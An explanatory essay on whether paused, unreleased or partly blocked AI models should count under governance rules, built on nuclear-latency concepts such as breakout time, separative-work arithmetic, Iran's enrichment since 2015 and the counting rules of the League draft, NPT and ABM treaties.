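# Whether paused or withheld AI capabilities that can be quickly restored should count under governance

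## What latent capacity is, and why the question arises for AI

Latent capacity is the ability to produce a weapon or technology soon, without currently producing or using it. The idea comes mainly from the study of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers can pause work on a system, or withhold a finished one, and keep everything they need to resume work or release it.

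Japan is the usual example of latent nuclear capacity. It enriches uranium and has extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel, as Alvin Chew describes in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026). It has no bomb, and international inspectors monitor its stocks. According to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have at least a crude nuclear device within a year.

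An AI developer can be in a similar position. If it stops training its strongest model but keeps the chips, the staff and all the checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), it could resume from the last checkpoint within days.

The question is whether a rule that limits warheads or trained models should also apply to a state or developer that doesn't yet have one but could soon. A lawmaker or treaty negotiator can count what is in use, what exists, or what could exist soon. A warhead on a missile and a model that answers customers are in use. A warhead in a storeroom and a trained model on a disk that nobody may run exist but are not in use. A state with an enrichment plant could soon have a warhead, and a developer with a half-trained model and the chips to complete it could soon have a trained one. A rule that counts only use leaves out most of what might worry a neighbour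 or a regulator. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from rules that count what could exist soon, because they cover nearly all of those worries but also a good deal that is harmless.

### Capacity, possession and intention

Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* describes the "nuclear latency" question as how quickly a government could build a nuclear weapon if it chose to. The problem with measuring latency by time is that every industrial state has some degree of it. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, the former US official Christopher Ford calls latency "in some sense the default condition of modern geopolitics", since in theory almost any reasonably sophisticated country could make a bomb if it really wanted one.

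Some scholars tie nuclear latency to the hardest step in building a weapon, because a term that covered every country with physicists and steelworks would be of little use. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, defines it as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two processes that yield the explosive core of a weapon. Specialists have not settled on how precise the definition should be. At a 2014 workshop summarised in the Wilson Center's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, some participants wanted a precise, agreed definition and others wanted a general one.

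Latent capacity is also much more common than possession. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them acquired arsenals. Capacity was therefore a poor predictor of possession in that period, although the count does not show how many of the other 21 would have built arsenals without the treaties, alliances and threats that held them back.

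A state possesses a weapon once the weapon exists, whether or not the state admits it. Israel neither confirms nor denies having the bomb, but *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* leaves it out of the latent group after 1967, when it was widely believed to have assembled its first one. A disassembled weapon is harder to classify. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, uses the term "non-weaponized deterrence" for a state that stores the fissile cores apart from the rest of the weapon and can assemble them within hours or days. He lists this separately from latent deterrence, in which a state stockpiles material but has no weapon to assemble. Some AI models are more like a disassembled bomb than an enrichment plant.

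A state can have latent capacity without intending to build weapons, for example if it acquired enrichment plants only to fuel its power stations. Hedging means keeping that capacity on purpose, as insurance or for bargaining. Eisenstadt describes it as latency plus intent. Analysts in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, and Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, attributes the failure of that forecast partly to states that reversed course, held back or hedged. Levite places hedging between pursuing the bomb and giving up the pursuit.

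In practice, outsiders have to infer intention from conduct. In *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Carlson also distinguishes latency from hedging by how soon a state could have a bomb. With latency, a bomb may be some years away. A hedging state could have one within several weeks to a few years, because it has also done some weapon design and worked on missiles or other means of delivery. But much of that work is hard to detect, and much of it has civil uses. Carlson concedes that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification.

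This leads to a disagreement about whether rules should target the intention to build a weapon or the capacity to build one. Chew, writing for RSIS, argues that discouraging the intention matters more, and Japan is his main evidence. Carlson accepts that Japan's commitment against nuclear weapons is strong and long-standing, but he points out that even Japan could change its position, and that some Japanese politicians have defended fuel plants as a way to keep the weapons option open. The case for counting capacity is that a government can change its mind quickly, while building or dismantling a plant takes years.

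Two more terms describe how latent capacity becomes actual capacity. Breakout time is the time from a decision to break a limit until the prohibited thing exists, using known facilities and stocks. Nuclear analysts normally measure it only until the state has enough weapon-grade material for one device, and Eisenstadt notes that making a weapon from the material takes additional time. When a state uses secret facilities rather than known ones, analysts call this sneak-out. They have applied these terms most to Iran's programme.

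Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that its owner dismantled, destroyed or gave up. In 1984, Jonathan Schell, an American advocate of disarmament, proposed that the nuclear powers take their warheads apart but keep the capacity to make new ones in a war. Ford, in New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, distinguishes this kind of capacity, which a state keeps deliberately, from the capacity that any state has as a by-product of civil nuclear technology. The by-product capacity would exist even in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons.

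### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors run on low-enriched uranium at 3 to 5 per cent, and some planned small reactors will need 5 to 20 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and as weapon-grade at about 90 per cent or more.

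Most enrichment plants use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a gas containing uranium at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules with uranium-238 drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect large numbers of them in cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

A fuel plant worries arms controllers because most of the sorting needed to make weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 4 per cent used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms, which leaves 175. Removing another 140 gives 20 per cent, and removing about 27 more gives 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 with the waste, and the work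 does not follow the atom count exactly, but most of it still comes before the 4 per cent mark. Carlson adds that no established enrichment technology has an inherent barrier against making highly enriched uranium, and that centrifuge plants are especially easy to adapt.

A state that has fissile material still needs a weapon design, precisely shaped explosives, a source of neutrons to start the reaction and a way to deliver the weapon. For this reason, Carlson calls it simplistic to describe Japan as one turn of a screwdriver away from a bomb.

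### What an AI developer holds

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Training the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. "Compute" means either this computing capacity or the number of calculations a job takes.

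Chips fail during such long runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the weights and other information the training program needs to continue. They can therefore almost always resume an interrupted run, even if they stopped it for another reason.

Developers do further training after the main run, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and a test or another model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can apply more of this training to a model that already works well, so "finished" is a loose term in AI. Today's product may be the starting point for a stronger one, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually a working but weaker model.

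Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. Developers use three safeguards to limit what outside users can do: they train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict who gets access. Refusal training changes the weights, but filters and access limits are separate from them, so the developer can switch these off without any training. The developer can also use the model internally, for example to write software or help with research on the next model. This may start long before the public sees the model, or happen without any release.

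The common comparison between chips and uranium is only partly sound. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the main objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), under the motto "fissile material is not compute". Inspectors can use physics to determine, mostly in advance, how much enriched uranium or plutonium is a significant quantity. Nobody can set an equivalent threshold for compute with similar confidence, because a model's danger also depends on its data, training methods and architecture. A count of chips is therefore a weaker guide to what a developer could soon have than a count of centrifuges is to what a state could soon have.

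### Three situations that "pause" can describe

News reports and company statements use "pause" for situations that differ in how quickly the capability could be restored. Participants at the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report complained that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as a single object, and the same happens when people treat all pauses as alike.

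In stopped development, a developer interrupts a training run or postpones a planned one. The capability does not exist yet, and even the developer can only estimate what the finished model could do. This is latent capacity in the nuclear sense, and the checkpoints and chips correspond to the enrichment plant.

A finished but unreleased model is different because the capability already exists. The developer has trained the model, and perhaps tested it, but has decided not to offer it. Calling this capability latent stretches the word. The nearest nuclear parallel is a bomb kept in separate parts, and even that understates how ready the capability is if the developer's own staff use the model every day. A company that says it has "paused" a model may have paused its release, its internal use or both.

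When a developer blocks some of a model's functions, the model is already on the market, but safeguards hold back part of what it can do, such as advanced hacking. The blocked capability exists, and it may also be in use if the developer unlocks it for selected customers. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards without the developer's consent, a risk that the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought was greater for AI than for nuclear material.

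A capability in the first of these situations is paused, and a capability in either of the others is withheld. Restoration time is the time needed to bring any of them back into use. It is similar to breakout time for uranium, except that restoring an AI capability need not break any rule. Developers make money by selling models, and one that stops a run will often say openly that it means to resume. Eisenstadt's formula, capacity plus intent, would make every such developer a hedger. The formula suits nuclear weapons, which are forbidden to most states, but no comparable ban covers advanced AI models in general.

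### Who would regulate whom

A government can regulate the developers on its territory by demanding records, sending inspectors and imposing fines. It can therefore learn about checkpoints and unreleased models if the law gives it the right to ask. But private firms lead AI development. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this limits how far the US government can steer development directly, whereas it ran its own nuclear weapons programme from the start. Some participants in the roundtable wanted the government to rely on existing corporate and tort law.

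States can also try to bind each other by agreement. No authority stands above them, so each has to consider that the other might restart in secret and pull ahead. How quickly a rival could restore a paused model therefore matters to them in much the way that breakout time does. The roundtable participants doubted that anyone could build a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, and thought small agreements and regular expert talks were more plausible starting points.

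A developer can also bind itself by publishing a policy that commits it to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. It has the best information about its own models and doesn't need an inspector to get it. But the managers who order the pause can also end it, so the commitment lasts only as long as they want it to, unless a law or contract lets outsiders enforce it.

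## How breakout time is defined and calculated

### The warning test of 1946

Long before anyone spoke of breakout time, governments were judging nuclear controls by how much warning they would give. In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), set several tests for a workable plan, including that its danger signals must "flash early enough" for other nations to act.

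The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a ban on bombs. A country makes reactor fuel and bomb material by much the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. A single diffusion plant (the large enrichment plant of the day) would need about 300 inspectors. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

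The authority would spread its plants among several countries, and it could not defend them against the host country's army. The consultants accepted this because a seizure would be obvious and would bring no quick military advantage. Their report, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, puts the delay at "a year or more" between a seizure and enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Other countries would have similar plants on their own soil and could use that time to arm. The consultants wanted stocks of bomb material to be as small and dilute as good engineering allowed, to preserve the delay.

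They also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel would work badly in a bomb. Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb programme, including Oppenheimer, soon qualified this in a statement that the State Department released on 9 April 1946. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a plant to reverse the denaturing and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if the plant already existed. They wrote that it would be unwise to count on having a year unless there was reasonable assurance that nobody had such a plant.

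The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations later in 1946, but inspectors have used the warning test ever since. Old and new figures are hard to compare because the endpoint has changed. The consultants' estimate of one year was the time needed to build an arsenal big enough to matter in a war, whereas breakout time is normally the time needed to produce enough material for one device.

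### Significant quantities and timely detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines "early enough" in terms of quantities and times. It starts with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. About 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

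The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form takes 7 to 10 days, and a pure compound such as an oxide takes one to three weeks. Spent reactor fuel takes one to three months because the state has to extract the plutonium first, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months.

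These figures are cautious because the agency assumes that the state has already built all the workshops it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. However, conversion time excludes moving the stolen material to the workshop and assembling the device. It starts roughly when breakout time ends, once the state has the material.

The agency uses conversion times to decide how often its inspectors need to check. Its traditional goals are to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, within three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Specialists call this timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough for others to respond before it succeeds. The goals follow the conversion times only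 loosely, so a monthly check on uranium metal could come three weeks after a state had finished making the weapon's parts.

Detection is useful only if it leaves others time to act. The response window runs from the start of a violation until others can no longer respond effectively, and slow detection uses up part of it. If a state needs twelve months to break out and inspectors notice after one, other governments have eleven months for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack. If the state needs one week, inspectors who visit monthly find the breakout already complete.

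### The separative-work calculation

For uranium, the main part of breakout time is a matter of arithmetic. Engineers measure the output of an enrichment plant in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of isotopes the plant has done. An enrichment plant takes in feed and splits it into a richer product and a poorer waste stream, called tails. The work depends on the mass of each stream and on its concentration of uranium-235:

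SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 concentrations as fractions. The value function V measures how well sorted a mixture is. It is zero when uranium-235 and uranium-238 are present in equal amounts, and it rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Natural uranium has quite a high value because it is nearly pure uranium-238. The plant's work is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed.

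Because enrichment conserves uranium-235, the feed required is F = P · (p − w) / (f − w). If a state wants 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, starts with natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails, it needs about 6,070 kg of feed and produces about 6,040 kg of waste. The product contributes 49 units and the waste 34,856. Subtracting 29,541 for the feed leaves 5,364 SWU, or roughly 5,400.

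Suppose the state instead starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent and leaves tails at 20 per cent. It needs only 48.7 kg of feed and leaves 20.9 kg of tails. The same formula gives 48.9 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU, a little over 1 per cent of the work in the first case.

Dividing the work required by the plant's capacity gives the time needed. The table shows this time for a plant that produces 5,000 SWU a year and adds two intermediate starting points.

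| Starting material | Left in the tails | Uranium needed | Work for 27.8 kg at 90% | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,070 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 4% | 1% | 825 kg | 1,230 SWU | 3 months |
| 20% | 4% | 149 kg | 280 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

The same machines thus need a year or less than a week, depending on what uranium the state has already stockpiled. The state had to do about 6,100 SWU beforehand to make the 49 kg of 60 per cent uranium in the last row from natural uranium, again with 0.3 per cent tails. It could do this openly and slowly, perhaps without breaking any rule. Once a state has a stock of enriched uranium, most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done, and a limit on centrifuges alone does not address that work. A checkpoint from a long training run similarly preserves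 completed work, although no comparable formula exists for calculating how much remains.

The state can choose the tails assay, which is the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste. A higher tails assay requires more feed but less separative work. With natural uranium, going from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent cuts the work from about 5,360 to 4,740 SWU and raises the feed from about 6 to 8 tonnes. A state in a hurry with a large stock will leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which is why the table uses higher tails assays for more enriched feed.

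These are minimum times. Operators need days or weeks to reconnect cascades for a higher enrichment level and get them running steadily, and some machines break. In the last row, these delays could easily take longer than the enrichment itself.

### The one-year target in the 2015 Iran agreement

The clearest use of breakout time in a negotiation was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Before the deal, the US government estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. American negotiators wanted to extend this to at least a year and keep it there for ten years. They argued that a year would be long enough to detect a violation, try diplomacy and sanctions, and prepare military action if those failed.

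The agreement limited both parts of the calculation. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, down from about 10,000 running and about 19,000 installed. For fifteen years, it could enrich only to 3.67 per cent and keep only 300 kg of the enriched gas, uranium hexafluoride. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched material.

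Under the formula, these limits give a breakout time of about a year. The permitted stock already contained about 940 of the 5,360 SWU needed, which left Iran about 4,420 to do. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge produces less than one SWU a year. If the figure is between 0.8 and 1, 5,060 of them would need between ten and a half and thirteen months. The pre-deal estimate also roughly fits the formula. Iran then had plenty of uranium enriched to around 4 per cent, and 10,000 machines could have done the remaining 1,230 SWU in about fifty days, plus the time to rearrange the cascades. Official models were more detailed, since Iran could also have tried to reinstall the machines it had removed.

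The limits on centrifuges and on the uranium stockpile worked only in combination. If Iran had kept to 5,060 centrifuges but built up a large stockpile of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, its breakout time would have fallen to about three months.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. It installed better centrifuges and in 2021 started to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. By then the growth in Iran's uranium stock had affected the calculation far more than any visible change in the number of buildings or machines.

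### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it with strikes on the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the campaign began. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe, also reported the agency's figures of 184.1 kg enriched up to 20 per cent and 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in total.

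Journalists usually describe the 60 per cent stock as enough for ten bombs. The 440.9 kg stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. If Iran enriched it further and left tails at 20 per cent enrichment, it would get enough material for nine bombs. This would take about 560 SWU, or six weeks at a plant of the size the 2015 agreement allowed.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which carries a Reuters investigation from May 2026. Nobody outside Iran can say what became of the uranium stock. The IAEA believes that about half the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has been unable to check because Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the strikes.

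A second US-Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and did not restore access. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a restricted report that Bloomberg saw on 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before June 2025 its staff had inspected Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

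Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify Iran's uranium stockpile is a gap in control and does not prove diversion, and that the 440.9 kg figure is the stock in June 2025, not a current inventory. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* notes that before the 2025 war the IAEA had seen "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme.

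According to Reuters' sources, US intelligence agencies estimated before June 2025 that Iran could make the material and build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and the first two months of the 2026 war did not change it. The sources attributed the unchanged estimate partly to the second campaign's focus on conventional forces. In August 2026, experts cited by the Israeli news site ynet still thought Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. Ynet also reported that US intelligence believed the store at Isfahan was still accessible.

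The White House spokeswoman, by contrast, said in May 2026 that the first strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and that the second campaign had wrecked the defence industry around them. IAEA head Rafael Grossi took a position in between, telling French radio in November 2025 that the strikes had been devastating and had set Iran back considerably, but that a country with enough knowledge and technical ability can rebuild.

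Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Iran can fairly be said to have lost nearly all the working enrichment plants it had declared, but it may have lost little of its enriched uranium stock, which by the arithmetic above counts for more. If Iran can dig out the 60 per cent uranium, it needs about 62 SWU per bomb, which a plant a tenth the size of the one the 2015 agreement permitted could supply in six or seven weeks. The intelligence estimate of nine to twelve months is therefore plausible only if most of that time goes to other steps, such as recovering the material, building or repairing a plant, and making the weapon. If the stock is lost under rubble, Iran would have to start from uranium enriched to a much lower level, and even a year seems too short an estimate.

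The uncertainty may also suit Iran. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes a shift in the country's nuclear doctrine from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity.

### Objections to the measure

Breakout time leaves out the work of making the weapon, so critics are right that a headline figure of twelve days makes the danger sound closer than it is. Loose reporting makes this worse. Israel National News' *US report* gives the intelligence estimate of nine months to a year as Iran's "breakout time", although it covers building the weapon too. A reader who compared it with Kahl's twelve days would conclude that the strikes had multiplied Iran's breakout time by about thirty. The earlier estimate of the same kind was three to six months, so the strikes doubled or tripled the time to a weapon.

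Defenders of breakout time reply that enriching uranium is the last step outsiders have a good chance of seeing. Centrifuge plants need halls, power and machines, and inspectors can count what goes in and comes out. Once the state has 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium, it can move it to an ordinary-looking workshop, and then nobody else knows where to send inspectors or aircraft. Defenders therefore treat producing that material as the end of the period in which others can reliably respond. This is a good reason for negotiators to set limits by breakout time, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a country is twelve days from a bomb. Analysts who want to describe the danger should give both the breakout time and the time needed to build a weapon.

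Sneak-out is a more serious problem, because a state that expects a military response has good reason to avoid its known plants. The twelve scientists saw this in April 1946, when they refused to promise a year's warning unless others could rule out hidden separation plants. In a current example, Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the bombing began the next day, before the planned inspection. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or what condition it is in. A new and worrying report in September concerned another underground site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

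Negotiators can answer that they never relied on breakout time to deal with secret plants. The 2015 agreement covered those plants separately by monitoring uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five years and centrifuge parts for twenty, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain. The 1946 consultants had similarly argued that a state could conceal one plant but hardly every step from the mine to the bomb. This is a good answer for a state that starts with natural uranium, but a much weaker one when several hundred kilograms of 60 per cent uranium are missing. A large enriched stock makes breakout faster, and it also makes sneak-out easier because the state no longer needs the mine, the conversion plant or most of the centrifuges.

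Some breakout estimates also look more precise than they are. Nobody outside a plant knows exactly how much each centrifuge produces, how many will fail or how much uranium-235 the operators will leave in the tails. For the 2015 limits, raising the assumed output per centrifuge from 0.8 to 1 SWU a year shortens the estimate by more than two months. An estimate in days, like Kahl's, has similar errors, and rearranging the cascades could alone delay operators by longer than that.

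Negotiators can tolerate these errors because the differences they care about are large. No reasonable choice of tails assay or centrifuge output would cut the breakout time under the 2015 limits to two weeks, or raise Iran's 2023 breakout time to a year. A government that applies the same assumptions before and after a change can also trust the direction of the result. But these comparisons require knowing roughly what the state has, and since June 2025 the status of Iran's enriched uranium stock has been unknown. Depending on whether Iran can reach that stock, a small plant could take a few weeks or several years to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb.

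## Treaties that counted capacity and treaties that counted only weapons

A state can be weeks away from having a bomb without breaking any law. Its legal position depends on the treaty's counting rule, which defines what counts against a limit. Negotiators have written such rules for a century and still disagree about whether the ability to make or deploy a weapon should count as having it.

### "War potential" at the League of Nations

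In May 1926 a League of Nations commission began preparing a general disarmament treaty. The delegates worked from a questionnaire approved by the League's Council, according to Hansard (1926), the record of debates in the British Parliament. One question was whether a treaty could limit the strength a country might reach in a long war, or only the forces it kept in peacetime.

French delegates wanted the treaty to take account of "war potential", chiefly manpower and industry. The peace settlement of 1919 had cut the German army to 100,000 men, but Germany still had over 60 million people to France's 40 million, and much more heavy industry. A treaty that counted only soldiers and guns would make France look far stronger than Germany, and the French expected that advantage to disappear once Germany mobilised. Britain and the United States opposed the French position. In October, *Difficulties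 of Disarmament* (Manawatu Times, 1926), a cable from Paris printed in New Zealand, reported that the commission had sided with France.

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) limited each country's "average daily effectives", the total days of duty its troops served in a year divided by the number of days in the year. This formula did not count steelworks or trained reservists living at home. Leaving out reservists suited France, which had many because of conscription. Germany, which could not conscript under the peace treaty, wanted reservists counted, while France wanted to count the kind of potential that Germany had more of.

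The draft did cover one civilian industry, aviation. It asked governments not to require military features in civil aircraft, so airlines could grow freely but states were not supposed to order bombers disguised as airliners.

The conference meant to turn the draft into a treaty opened in 1932, but Germany walked out the following year and it failed. Germany's rapid rearmament afterwards confirmed the French worry about industry, but it does not show that a limit on war potential would have worked, because nobody had found a way to express population and steel output in the same units as regiments, and no industrial state was offering to give up either.

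The victors of the First World War limited Germany's industrial capacity. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany could make arms only in factories that the Allied governments approved, and it had to close the others. It could not make or import poison gas, a ban that the United Nations treats as a precursor to the Biological Weapons Convention. But Germany had lost the war and had no real say in the terms.

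### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the meaning of "manufacture"

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, rests on the idea that only five states may possess nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. APLN (2026), a network of nuclear policy specialists in the Asia-Pacific, traces this idea to the first two articles. In Article II, all other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons or to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Article III requires them to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

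A member without nuclear weapons may therefore lawfully have the latent capacity to make them. It may enrich uranium or separate plutonium, as long as inspectors can check the material and none of it goes into a bomb. Japan and West Germany probably would not have joined otherwise, since both planned large nuclear power industries and did not want to depend on the nuclear-armed states for fuel.

The treaty bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons but does not define "manufacture", which could begin anywhere between mining uranium and finishing a bomb. In 1968 William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave senators a test based on purpose. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, sets out this test, which became known as the Foster criteria. Evidence that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. A state would be "manufacturing"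 if it built an experimental prototype or made components that are useful only in a bomb. Inspection would help to allay suspicion but would not prove compliance. Foster added that enriching uranium, or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, would not in itself be a violation as long as inspectors had access.

Other governments noticed how much this allowed. An Australian official reported home that any activity short of receiving, manufacturing or acquiring a nuclear explosive would be legal. According to Bailey's *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*, how far the ban covered research, development and production depended on how broadly one read "manufacture". A nuclear-armed state could even help with any activity the word didn't cover.

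The word "peaceful" is no clearer. *What's Intent Got to Do With It*, a law review article, finds no agreed definition and notes that the United States has long read it as non-aggressive rather than non-military. On that reading, fuel for a submarine's reactor can be peaceful. This matters in practice because some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and standard inspection agreements let a state withdraw such fuel from inspection.

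The drafters were much stricter about explosives. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts, but the same devices could also destroy a city. The treaty therefore bans nuclear explosive devices of any purpose for states without nuclear weapons. In a statement on the draft, now in the National Security Archive, the United States offered to carry out peaceful explosions for those states instead.

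The gap around "manufacture" mattered most in Iran. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of bomb-related work until the end of 2003. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and governments never settled whether this amounted to manufacture. Instead of using the word, the 2015 nuclear agreement listed activities that Iran would not undertake, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions and work on certain detonation systems. An inspector or a court can apply such a list more easily than a test of purpose, but a state can look for preparations that the list omits.

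### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles. Each feared that an opponent with a good defence might risk striking first, and that both sides would keep building missiles to overcome the other's defences. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they promised not to deploy a defence of their national territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The second promise covers capacity directly, because a state could break it without having a nationwide defence.

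The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers per site. Factories can build interceptors and launchers fairly quickly once production is running. The large radars that track incoming warheads and direct interceptors take years to build, and satellites can photograph them during construction. A state that already had the radars would have finished the slowest part of building a missile defense, so the negotiators concentrated on radars.

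The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) explains that the treaty did not limit the number of early-warning radars, because both countries needed warning of an attack. But any new ones had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they could contribute little to defending points in the interior, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library contains two more rules against hidden capacity. Neither side could build systems for reloading launchers rapidly, since these would have made the limit of 100 launchers meaningless. Neither side could give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to intercept long-range missiles, or test them in that role.

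In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 800 km from the nearest border, according to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, and faced across Soviet territory. In 1984 the United States called it a violation of the treaty. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

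The rule gave the Americans warning while the Soviet Union had no nationwide defence and would have needed years to build one. They did not have to prove what the radar was for, because a map was enough to show that it was in the wrong place. But a rule based on location can also prohibit a radar that was not built for missile defence. Many specialists now think Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, and that Soviet planners put it there because building in the far north would have cost more.

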